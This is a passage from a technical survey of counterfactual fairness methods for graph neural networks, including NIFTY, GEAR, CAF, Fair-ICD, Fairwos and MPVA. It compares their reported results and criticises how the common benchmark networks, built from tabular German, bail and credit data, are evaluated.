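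That bound holds for one layer but can fail for two, because the proof leaves out effects that return through the neighbours. Suppose A is the only feature, every weight is 1, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged. After one layer, Bob's A is part of his own representation and of Alice's and Carol's. The second layer adds these three representations, so Bob's A counts three times, and switching it changes his representation by 3. Even a correct bound of 1 would not guarantee fairness, because a change of that size could still alter a prediction.

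Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY on 1,000 clients of a German bank, 18,876 defendants released on bail by American courts and 30,000 credit-card users. The protected attributes were gender, race and age respectively. They measured unfairness as the percentage of people whose predicted label changes when only their protected attribute is switched. Across five designs of graph neural network, NIFTY reduced this percentage by 92% on average. The table gives some of the results for GCN and GraphSAGE, two standard designs. F1 measures accuracy out of 100 by combining the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds.

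| Data and design | Unfairness without NIFTY | Unfairness with NIFTY | F1 without NIFTY | F1 with NIFTY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German, GCN | 21.4% | 1.1% | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| Bail, GCN | 9.0% | 0.8% | 77.5 | 69.2 |
| Bail, GraphSAGE | 6.4% | 0.5% | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| Credit, GraphSAGE | 12.0% | 0.4% | 82.8 | 83.6 |

On the bail data, NIFTY lowered F1 by between 8 and 12 points in three of the five designs, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it does not sacrifice predictive performance. Dividing the weights seems to be the main cause of the drop. With GCN on the same data, the similarity loss alone reduced unfairness from 9.0% to 1.6% and left F1 at 76.2. Dividing the weights alone reduced unfairness only to 2.6% and lowered F1 to 67.5.

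The 92% reduction is also less impressive because a network that never receives the column for A would have an unfairness score of 0% without any special training. Agarwal and colleagues give no unfairness score for FairGCN, a competing method, because it does not take A as an input. The similarity loss also does not train the network to remove the effect of A on other features. NIFTY still reduced the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions by 44% on average, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to representations that contain less information about A. But with GraphSAGE on the bail data, it increased the gap from 1.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

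According to Ma and colleagues, NIFTY has a further weakness because it switches everyone's A in the same copy of the network, so the influences of different neighbours can cancel out. Alice has A = 1 and Carol has A = 0, so the average of their attributes is ½ both before and after the switch. A model that used this average in its prediction for Bob would receive no penalty for it.

### Generating a counterfactual network

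Ma and colleagues built GEAR, a method for graph counterfactual fairness, to estimate how features and ties would change if sensitive attributes were different. GEAR first trains a model to generate counterfactuals, then trains the node representations.

GEAR limits the calculation for each person to a group of 20, made up of that person and the 19 others with the highest importance scores. The scores come from personalised PageRank, which uses a random walk starting at the person in question. At each step, the walk either jumps back to the start, with a fixed probability, or moves to a random neighbour of the current person. Someone's importance is the share of time the walk spends at them. For example, if Alice and Carol are each linked only to Bob, and the walk jumps back half the time, Bob's importance to Alice is 1/3 and Carol's is 1/12. In tests on the bail data, larger groups made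 the representations fairer, but the improvement slowed beyond 20 people.

**Learning the background variables.** A variational autoencoder compresses each person's data into a list of numbers, h, and learns to rebuild the features and ties of the whole group from everyone's h and A. The list h is supposed to play the part of U, so it should contain no information about A. To enforce this, GEAR trains a second network, called an adversary, to guess from the lists which of four ranges contains the group's average A. The autoencoder's loss is

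reconstruction error + distance of h from a standard normal distribution + β × the adversary's success,

with β = 10. The two networks train in turn, so the adversary keeps looking for traces of A and the autoencoder keeps trying to remove them. This approach assumes that nothing causes A. If something did, part of U would be correlated with A, and the adversary would push the autoencoder to discard it.

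**Generating counterfactuals.** GEAR then changes some values of A, keeps every h fixed, and rebuilds the group's features and ties. In one version, it changes only the central person's A. In two others, it keeps that person's A the same and gives the other 19 people random values of A.

**Training the representations.** Let zᵢ be person i's representation in the original group, zᵢ′ the representation after the person's own A has changed, and zᵢ″ the average representation over the two versions with random values for the others. The final loss is

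prediction error + λ × (1/n) Σᵢ [(1 − κ) d(zᵢ, zᵢ′) + κ d(zᵢ, zᵢ″)] + μ‖θ‖²,

with λ = 0.6 and κ = 0.4. The last term discourages large weights θ in the network.

Ma and colleagues tested GEAR on the bail and credit data and on an artificial network of 2,000 people, in which A affects people's features, their ties and their neighbours' labels. They measured unfairness as the share of predicted labels that switched when they reassigned A across the whole network and recomputed features and ties. For the real data, they recomputed these with a simple causal model they had fitted themselves. The table compares GEAR with an ordinary GraphSAGE network and with the GraphSAGE version of NIFTY.

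| | Artificial | Bail | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfairness, GraphSAGE | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| Unfairness, NIFTY | 0.147 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Unfairness, GEAR | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy, GraphSAGE | 0.712 | 0.854 | 0.739 |
| Accuracy, NIFTY | 0.664 | 0.823 | 0.751 |
| Accuracy, GEAR | 0.718 | 0.852 | 0.755 |

GEAR was the fairest method on all three data sets and about as accurate as the ordinary network. It differed most from NIFTY on the artificial data, where NIFTY's assumption that A causes nothing else is false by construction. Ma and colleagues also removed parts of GEAR to see how much each contributed to fairness. The next table gives the unfairness of each version.

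| Version of GEAR | Artificial | Bail | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Flips A without regenerating features and ties | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Never changes the person's own A | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Never changes the other people's A | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Uses no counterfactuals | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.028 |

Changing other people's attributes matters more than changing the person's own, which supports Ma and colleagues' view that fairness methods should not ignore neighbours. Surprisingly, GEAR without any counterfactuals (the last row) scored 0.012 on the artificial data, compared with 0.172 for an ordinary GraphSAGE network. Something other than the fairness penalty therefore produced more than half of GEAR's improvement over GraphSAGE on every data set, and over 90% of it on the artificial data. Limiting each calculation to 20 people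 may be the reason, but Ma and colleagues do not discuss this. Regenerating features and ties, the most elaborate part of the method, lowered unfairness by only 0.003 or 0.004.

The groups' rates of positive predictions also cast doubt on the scores for the real data. If nothing causes A, as GEAR assumes, and almost no prediction depends on it, both groups should receive positive predictions at nearly the same rate. With GEAR, the rates differed by 5.8 percentage points on the bail data and 10.4 points on the credit data, although only 0.3% and 0.1% of predictions depend on A according to the scores. Either A is related to the features other than by causing them, or the causal model used for scoring misses part of A's effect.

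GEAR's training can also overlook some kinds of unfairness. It changes either Bob's attribute or the other people's, never both at once, so it would not detect the unfairness in the earlier score that gains a point only if Bob and Carol both have A = 1. It also uses only two random assignments of the 524,288 possible for 19 people. GEAR averages the representations from these two assignments before comparing the average with the original, so opposite changes can cancel. For example, if a single-number representation rises by 1 under one assignment and falls by 1 under the other, the average does not change.

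One response is to search for the worst cases instead of drawing cases at random. In *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one component to find the changes to a representation that disrupt the model most, and another to detect information about A that has leaked into the representation. Their method, FairSNR, was fairer and more accurate than earlier methods on real networks. But it intervenes on representations instead of people's attributes, and a change to a list of numbers may not correspond to anything that could have happened to a person.

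Many different generators can fit the same data, which is a more basic difficulty. In both of the earlier coin models, X = U and X = A XOR U, the background variable U is independent of A. An adversary that enforces independence therefore cannot determine which of the two GEAR's autoencoder learns, although they give opposite counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Fairness on Graphs* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier generating methods as often unidentifiable and always reliant on oversimplified causal relationships. Its method allows for hidden common causes of features and ties, and estimates them with an identifiable autoencoder, one designed so that the data can determine its hidden variables. Such a design has to restrict the equations, so the counterfactuals still depend on whether those restrictions are true.

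### Searching for a real counterpart

*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that flipping A and generating counterfactuals can both produce people who could not exist. Flipping ignores the effects of A, and a generator is trained without real counterfactuals that could correct its mistakes. The paper's method, CAF, searches the data for real people to use as counterfactuals. If a college rejected a woman, for example, CAF looks for a man with a similar background.

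CAF starts from a causal graph with two hidden variables:

A → E → features and ties ← C → Y.

The environment, E, is everything about a person that comes from A, and the content, C, is everything that determines the label Y. For a loan, C might be the financial habits that determine whether someone repays. E and C both affect the recorded features and ties, so A and Y are independent until we condition on the record. A model that predicts Y from the record is likely to mix E with C, which makes its predictions depend on A. CAF therefore tries to separate E from C.

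1. It trains an ordinary graph neural network on the people whose labels are known and uses it to guess the missing labels.
2. It splits each person's representation into two halves, c for content and e for environment.
3. For each person, it finds the ten people with the most similar representations who have the other value of A but the same label. Training makes their c more alike.
4. It also finds the ten most similar people who have the same value of A but a different label. Training makes their e more alike.
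5. The classifier predicts Y from c alone. Further penalties push c and e to be at right angles, so that they hold different information, and require that the two together contain enough information to rebuild the ties.

The requirement to rebuild the ties protects against a model that removes differences by discarding most of its information about people. Guo and colleagues point out that the need to predict the label is the only such safeguard for the representations in NIFTY and GEAR. CAF repeats its search every ten rounds of training because the representations keep changing.

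CAF was tested against true counterfactuals on an artificial network of 2,000 people. When A was switched for everyone, 7.1% of CAF's predictions changed, compared with 11.8% for an ordinary GraphSAGE network. CAF was also more accurate, with an F1 of 94.6 against GraphSAGE's 86.9. Removing the penalties that separate c from e raised CAF's share of changed predictions to 10.4%, and removing the requirement to rebuild the ties raised it to 8.3%. CAF was fairer than NIFTY and GEAR on these data, and the representations of its stand-ins were closer to those of the true counterfactuals. However, CAF is still some way from counterfactual fairness, because about 7% of its predictions depend on A.

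Guo and colleagues report only group measures of fairness for real data. The table gives the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points. CAF had the smallest gap on all three data sets. Predictive performance was scored out of 100 by how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and CAF's scores ranged from 2.7 points below GraphSAGE's to 0.9 points above.

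| Method | German | Bail | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphSAGE | 23.8 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| NIFTY | 7.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| GEAR | 8.6 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| CAF | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The search relies heavily on the labels. In CAF's causal graph, A does not affect Y and the two share no causes, but Kusner and colleagues designed their criterion partly for outcomes biased by discrimination. Suppose a college admitted men with an ability of at least 4 but women only with an ability of at least 6, and Y records its decisions. A woman with an ability of 5 was rejected but would have been admitted as a man. CAF considers only men with the same label, all of whom have an ability below 4. It then trains the network to give her the same content as these weaker applicants, which builds the college's bias into the part of the representation that is supposed to be fair.

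The causal graph implies that A and Y are independent, which a designer can check by comparing how often each label occurs in each group. If the rates differ, the graph is wrong, but equal rates would not show that the labels are fair. The artificial data could not reveal this error in the graph, because Guo and colleagues drew A and Y independently.

Even with unbiased labels, the search can select the wrong people. It compares whole representations, including e, so it selects members of the other group whose environment features are most like the person's own, although these features should differ in a counterfactual. Bob's closest match with A = 1 may have U = 0, and if the network learns to give them both the same content, it discards a real difference in their backgrounds.

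A later search method, RFCGNN+, also tries to correct biased labels. *Toward Fair Graph Neural Networks via Real Counterfactual Samples* (2024) bases this correction on a causal analysis of how the labels became biased, and combines it with a search for real counterfactuals and a modified form of message passing. Correcting the labels addresses CAF's main weakness, but any such correction needs assumptions about the bias, because the unbiased labels cannot be determined from the recorded ones alone.

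Searching can also help examine an existing classifier. In *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for pairs of people with very similar features and surroundings to whom a graph neural network gives different labels. Their index makes the search fast and works with any graph neural network. The pairs resemble violations of Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness more than of Definition 5, since two people with similar records may have different backgrounds. Auditors can still use the pairs to decide where to look, and Qiu and colleagues used them to make classifiers fairer and more accurate.

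### Changing the neighbours

Fair-ICD, the method in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, replaces a person's neighbours, rather than the person, with real stand-ins. It does this to stop message passing from giving members of a group similar representations.

1. If two neighbours belong to different groups, the program keeps their tie. If Bob and Carol belong to the same group, it looks among the people whose features are most similar to Carol's for someone from the other group, and ties Bob to that person instead.
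2. Some people have no good replacement, so a small neural network learns to predict the average features of a person's new neighbours from the person's own features. The program adds this prediction to everyone's original features.
3. An ordinary graph neural network uses the combined features to make predictions, while an adversary tries to guess A from its final representations. Training makes A harder to guess.

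The test used 66,569 members of Pokec, a Slovak social network, with region as the protected attribute and field of work as the label. Members had an average of 16.5 neighbours, 0.7 of them from the other region. After the replacements, the average number of neighbours from the other region rose to 8.1, and the number of members with none fell from 46,134 to 8,183.

| Design | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Fair-ICD | Gap in positive predictions, ordinary | Gap in positive predictions, Fair-ICD |
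| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 68.6% | 69.1% | 3.8 points | 0.7 points |
| GIN | 69.3% | 69.7% | 3.7 points | 1.4 points |
| GraphSAGE | 69.0% | 69.3% | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |

Fair-ICD reduced the gap with all three designs and slightly improved accuracy, but it is less clear that the new neighbours caused the improvement. The more closely a replacement from the other group matches the original neighbour's features, the less it changes the average of the neighbours' features that the network receives, apart from the column for A. The adversary may therefore account for much of the improvement, and the paper gives no results for the replacements without it.

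Fair-ICD is also only loosely connected to counterfactual fairness. Its replacements do not represent what Bob's network would have been if he had belonged to the other group, because the program does not model how his ties depend on A. The experiments measure demographic parity and equality of opportunity, so they cannot show how many individual predictions depend on A.

### When the protected attribute is missing

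All these methods need people's A during training, but privacy law or people's reluctance may keep a designer from collecting it. *Counterfactual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) deals with networks in which only some people disclose A. Its method, PCFGR, trains an estimator on the information people disclose. Estimating A is risky for counterfactual fairness, because a mistake in the estimated A also makes the inferred background wrong.

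Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*, consider the harder case in which nobody's A is available for training. They reason that if race influences postcodes and friendships, making a model depend less on these proxies should also make it depend less on race. Their method, Fairwos, has four steps.

1. An encoder learns to predict the labels and, in doing so, compresses each person's features and ties into a short list of numbers. Each number becomes a pseudo-attribute that stands in for A.
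2. For each pseudo-attribute, the program finds the most similar people who have the same label but a different value of that pseudo-attribute. As in CAF, an ordinary network guesses any missing labels.
3. Training penalises differences between each person's representation and those of the people found in the search.
4. The program gives each pseudo-attribute a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and updates these weights during training.

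Wang and colleagues used A only to measure fairness afterwards. The table compares Fairwos with an ordinary GCN on four of their six data sets. NBA covers 403 American basketball players, and Occupation covers Twitter users who work in psychology or computer science.

| Data and protected attribute | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Fairwos | Gap in positive predictions, ordinary | Gap in positive predictions, Fairwos |
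| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBA, nationality | 66.4% | 68.2% | 28.3 points | 10.2 points |
| Bail, race | 83.9% | 86.6% | 5.7 points | 5.1 points |
| Credit, age | 73.8% | 73.5% | 11.6 points | 9.2 points |
| Occupation, gender | 82.0% | 81.8% | 28.6 points | 25.2 points |

The gap for NBA players shrank by almost two thirds, but the results varied a lot between runs because there were so few players. The improvement on the other three data sets was modest, and on the bail data the gap in equality of opportunity grew slightly, from 3.4 to 3.9 points. Wang and colleagues found that the pseudo-attributes partly separate the real groups in the NBA and Occupation data. But the encoder selected them for their use in predicting the label, not for revealing A. Some may reflect legitimate differences between people, and the program cannot identify which ones without A.

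The rule for updating the weights also seems to work against its purpose. Wang and colleagues want to give more weight to a pseudo-attribute when the representations it produces differ more, since a large difference suggests a stronger influence on predictions. But their program chooses the weights wᵢ to minimise

Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ²,

where Dᵢ is the size of the difference for pseudo-attribute i, multiplied by a constant. The easiest way to make this sum small is to give large differences little weight. With two pseudo-attributes and differences of 0.2 and 0.8, the best weights are 0.65 and 0.35, so the pseudo-attribute with the greater apparent influence receives less correction.

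## How fairness on networks is measured

Nobody can observe counterfactual predictions, so an evaluator has to run the classifier on altered data. Deciding what to alter amounts to choosing a causal model, so every counterfactual fairness score depends on that model as well as on the classifier. Networks add a second difficulty, because the most commonly used network datasets contain no real relationships between people.

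### Two scores

Agarwal and colleagues scored NIFTY by its flip rate, the share of people whose predicted label changes when only their own sensitive attribute, A, changes. Dong and colleagues describe this as the usual measure of counterfactual fairness on networks. An evaluator can compute it without fitting a causal model, but still assumes one in which A affects neither features nor ties.

The flip rate counts only changes of label. If an applicant's estimated chance of repaying a loan moves from 51% to 99%, the label stays the same, but a move from 49% to 51% counts as a flip. In their work on tables, Zhou and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute change in the prediction itself. A single rate also does not show the direction of the changes. If 100 applicants' predictions flip, all 100 might have gained a loan in the other group, or half might have gained one and half lost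 one. Valério and colleagues therefore report two rates, one for negative predictions that become positive and one for positive predictions that become negative.

GEAR's score instead allows features and ties to change with A. It is the average share of people whose predicted label switches when Ma and colleagues set A to 1 for 0%, 50% or 100% of the network.

Group measures are a poor substitute for this score. FairGNN, a competing method in the same tests, trains an adversary to guess A from people's representations. On the artificial network, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions was 4.2 percentage points for FairGNN and 6.0 for an ordinary GCN. But changing A across the network switched 68% of FairGNN's predictions, compared with 10% of the GCN's.

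### Ground truth from a fitted model

Ma and colleagues wrote the equations for the artificial network themselves, so they could compute its true counterfactuals. For the bail and credit data they fitted a simple causal model and treated its output as the truth.

1. **Features.** They estimated the average of each feature in each group. To move someone to the other group, they added the other group's average to the person's feature and subtracted the average of the person's own group.
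2. **Ties.** They gave each pair of people a tie with probability σ(cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) + γ·same). Here cos measures how similar the two people's new features are, "same" is 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the total into a probability. They estimated γ from the data.

Suppose defendants average three prior offences in one group and two in the other. A defendant from the first group with five offences would then have four in the counterfactual world, under the same additive assumption as Level 3. This shift can also produce values that no real person could have. If 20% of the first group and 35% of the other are married, an unmarried person from the first group gets a value of 0.15 for being married. The model also leaves out interference between people's features, because changing one person's A changes only that person's features.

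The paper's rule for ties must leave out a step that the program includes, such as a cut-off. The cosine is never below −1, so if σ is the usual logistic function, the printed rule would give any two people from different groups at least a 27% chance of a tie. In the bail data, fewer than 0.2% of all pairs are tied.

The test still has some value because GEAR trains on counterfactuals from its own autoencoder, so a low score means that its predictions also stay stable under counterfactuals from a different source. But both sources could be wrong, and both assume that nothing causes A. Ma and colleagues say they tried other causal models with generally consistent results, but they publish only this one. Researchers in other fields also use fitted models this way. *ProCause* (2025), a paper on methods that recommend actions in business processes, warns that such evaluations may mislead if the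 fitted model estimates the counterfactuals badly.

### Networks made from tables

The origin of the ties, at least, is known, because Agarwal and colleagues created them from ordinary tables. They calculated the similarity of each pair of rows as 1/(1 + distance), where the distance measures how far apart the two people's features are. They tied two people together if their similarity reached a set percentage of the maximum.

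| Data | People | What the ties reflect | Threshold | Average ties per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 1,000 | Similar credit accounts | 80% | 44 |
| Bail | 18,876 | Similar criminal records and demographics | 60% | 34 |
| Credit | 30,000 | Similar spending and payments | 70% | 96 |

For example, if the maximum similarity is 1, two clients of the German bank have a tie when the distance between them is at most 0.25, since 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

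A tie between two defendants therefore means only that their records look alike. Courts in several American states released them between 1990 and 2009, and most of them presumably never met. One defendant's race cannot affect another's life through such a tie. These data don't capture the concerns that led researchers to study fairness on networks, such as a friend who hears about fewer vacancies or a bank that looks at an applicant's close contacts. Good results on these data are not evidence that a method would work on a social network, though it might.

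The construction also determines how the ties respond to a change in features, so an evaluator could recalculate the similarities from the counterfactual features and apply the threshold again. Ma and colleagues instead estimated a new rule, with a separate term for belonging to the same group.

*Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) points out that networks built from similarity tend to join people who resemble each other, which makes it hard to study how methods behave in other kinds of network. Scores on the "Credit" data set are also often not comparable between papers. The network has about 1.4 million ties in the version that Agarwal and colleagues used but only 137,377 in the version that Ma and colleagues used, and Dai and colleagues took sex as the protected attribute instead of age.

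### Comparing with a model that ignores the ties

Ties calculated from the features add no information that the features don't already contain. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, tested whether these ties help in practice by comparing three graph neural networks with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that reads each person's row separately. In the results table, the gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points.

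| | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German, accuracy | 71.4% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| German, gap | 7.3 | 36.7 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Bail, accuracy | 88.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 77.7% |
| Bail, gap | 0.8 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Credit, accuracy | 76.9% | 73.6% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Credit, gap | 2.3 | 11.5 | 4.4 | 8.6 |

On the bail and credit data, the MLP was the most accurate model and had the smallest gap. Qian and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the MLP beat the two fairness methods on every measure, since both methods had smaller gaps on the German data. But they have good evidence that these ties are of little use for prediction and may make predictions less fair.

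Another problem, which they do not discuss, is that a program could do well on these measures by giving everyone the more common label. It would be right about 70% of the time on the German data, where about 70% of clients are good credit risks, and about 78% of the time on the credit data. That is better than every model in the table on the credit data, and at most 1.5 points worse on the German data. The program's gap and flip rate would both be zero.

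A fairness score therefore means little without a measure of error, as Zhou and colleagues warn, but neither accuracy nor F1 is enough to identify a useless predictor on the German and credit data. A constant prediction would have an F1 score of about 82.4 on the German data, slightly higher than NIFTY's score there with a GCN. A measure of how well a model ranks people works better, because a constant prediction scores 50 out of 100 on it, while the models in the table scored between 62 and 74 on these two data sets. The bail data are more informative, because always choosing the more common label would be right only 62% of the time.

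Scores also depend on which version of a model the researcher keeps from training. Qian and colleagues found that the NIFTY study had used one rule to choose NIFTY's version and another to choose its competitor's. When they ran NIFTY on the German data under three rules from earlier work, the gap was 2.6, 5.6 or 8.2 points. On the basketball-player data, one rule selected a version of FairGNN with a gap and an F1 of zero, which apparently gave everyone the same label. Qian and colleagues propose a common rule that discards any version whose accuracy, ranking score or F1 falls too far below the best achieved, then takes the fairest of the rest.

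### Networks with real ties

Qian and colleagues also criticize the basketball data and two networks from Pokec, the Slovak social network, and conclude that all six data sets lack useful ties. Their results support this conclusion less well for these three real networks, where an ordinary GCN was 2.7 to 4.7 points more accurate than the MLP, so the ties did carry information. The fairness methods often lost that advantage.

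They offer replacements of varying quality for the older data sets. To make the German network more useful, they deleted 4,000 ties between people in the same group who had different labels, and added 2,500 between people in the same group who had the same label. The GCN's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%. But the labels now partly determine the ties, so the network represents real relationships even less well than before.

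The two new Twitter networks consist of real follower ties. One covers 3,508 professional basketball and baseball players, and models must predict each player's sport, with race as the protected attribute. The GCN was right 95% of the time and the MLP 67%, but the GCN's predictions had a gap of 81 points between races. That gap is weak evidence about fairness, because 92% of the white players in these data play baseball and 93% of the Black players play basketball. A perfect predictor would have a gap of 86 points.

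In *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, Sasaki (2025) calls the bail and credit networks essentially tabular data. Sasaki built three larger networks, the largest with 1.1 million people, from public knowledge graphs in which ties represent relationships such as parent and child. When training stopped at the most accurate version, NIFTY with a GCN had a larger gap than an ordinary GCN on eight of the study's nine data sets. NIFTY was not designed to reduce this gap, but its designers had reported large reductions as a side benefit. On the three new networks, the rule for stopping training accounted for about half of the variation in the fairness measures.

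None of these studies measured counterfactual fairness, which Sasaki leaves to future work. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) compares ten methods on group and individual fairness, and the method *Grad2Fair* (2026) relies on the gaps in demographic parity and equality of opportunity. Counterfactual scores thus come mainly from networks without real ties, and studies of real networks mostly report group measures. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026), on predicting ties, adds that evaluators have relied on too few real data sets to cover the different structures a network can have.

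### Tests with a known answer

Artificial data avoid the problem of missing counterfactuals, because a researcher who writes the equations can change A and run them again. Dai and colleagues used partly artificial data to test MPVA, their method for estimating the effect of changing everyone's attribute. They combined networks they had generated with the original features, O, of people in the credit data.

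1. A classifier estimates each person's probability of having A = 1 from O, and the program draws A at random with that probability.
2. The person's new features are x = g(A of the person and their neighbours) + O + noise, where g is a graph neural network with random weights.
3. Another classifier assigns the label Y on the basis of x.

These equations give the true effect of changing everyone's A on a trained model's rate of favourable predictions. The table gives results for D2, the data set with the larger effect.

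| Model | What training reduces besides error | Score on that measure | Accuracy | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GCN | Nothing | | 97.2% | 0.688 |
| Row-by-row model | Row-by-row causal effect | 0.007 | 90.9% | 0.698 |
| Parity model | Gap in favourable predictions | 0.009 | 88.3% | 0.187 |
| MPVA | Estimated effect of changing everyone | 0.002 | 94.9% | 0.007 |

The ordinary GCN scored only 0.046 on the row-by-row causal measure, which misses most of what the neighbours contribute. Training a model to reduce that score lowered its accuracy by six points and left the true effect almost unchanged. Enforcing parity reduced the true effect on D2, but on D1 the parity model's true effect was 0.422, compared with 0.196 for the ordinary GCN.

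MPVA estimated the ordinary GCN's effect on D2 as 0.672, close to the true 0.688, and its own classifier had a true effect of just 0.007. However, the data suit the method, because the equations split the neighbours' influence into the two steps that MPVA's theory requires, the noise is independent of the ties, and A does not affect the ties. O influences both A and the new features, which the theory does not allow, but this seems to have done little damage. When Dai and colleagues added a term that multiplies the neighbours' influence by the background variable, the error in the estimated effect rose from less than 0.01 to 0.11.

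They also compared MPVA with GEAR and FairGNN on D2, tuning each method to several levels of accuracy. MPVA's estimate of unfairness matched the true effect at every level, while the scores that GEAR and FairGNN are designed to reduce differed from it considerably. MPVA also had the best combination of accuracy and a small true effect.

GEAR is designed for graph counterfactual fairness rather than a small average effect, and its assumption that nothing causes A is false in D2. The result still counts against GEAR. If nobody's representation responded to any assignment of A, changing everyone's A could not change the average prediction, so a clear true effect means that GEAR did not achieve graph counterfactual fairness on these data. A small average effect does not show that MPVA achieves it, because individual changes can cancel out in an average, and Dai and colleagues do not report how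 many individual predictions change.

The true effect is unknown for the real credit and German data, so every method was scored with the causal model that MPVA had learned. MPVA's classifier was trained to do well under that same model and, as expected, had the lowest scores, 0.004 on the credit data and 0.003 on the German data. GEAR scored 0.028 on the credit data and 0.367 on the German data, where its standard deviation across runs was larger than its average.

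NIFTY scored 0.999 on the German data, which would mean that changing every client's sex reverses almost every prediction. Agarwal and colleagues had found a flip rate of only 1.1% for NIFTY with a GCN. The two scores concern different changes, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But few clients are likely to have neighbours of only one sex, so MPVA's model may be extrapolating far beyond its data. An ordinary GCN was right 97.6% of the time in this study but 71.5% in the tests by Qian and colleagues, which is hard to explain if both used the same version of the task.
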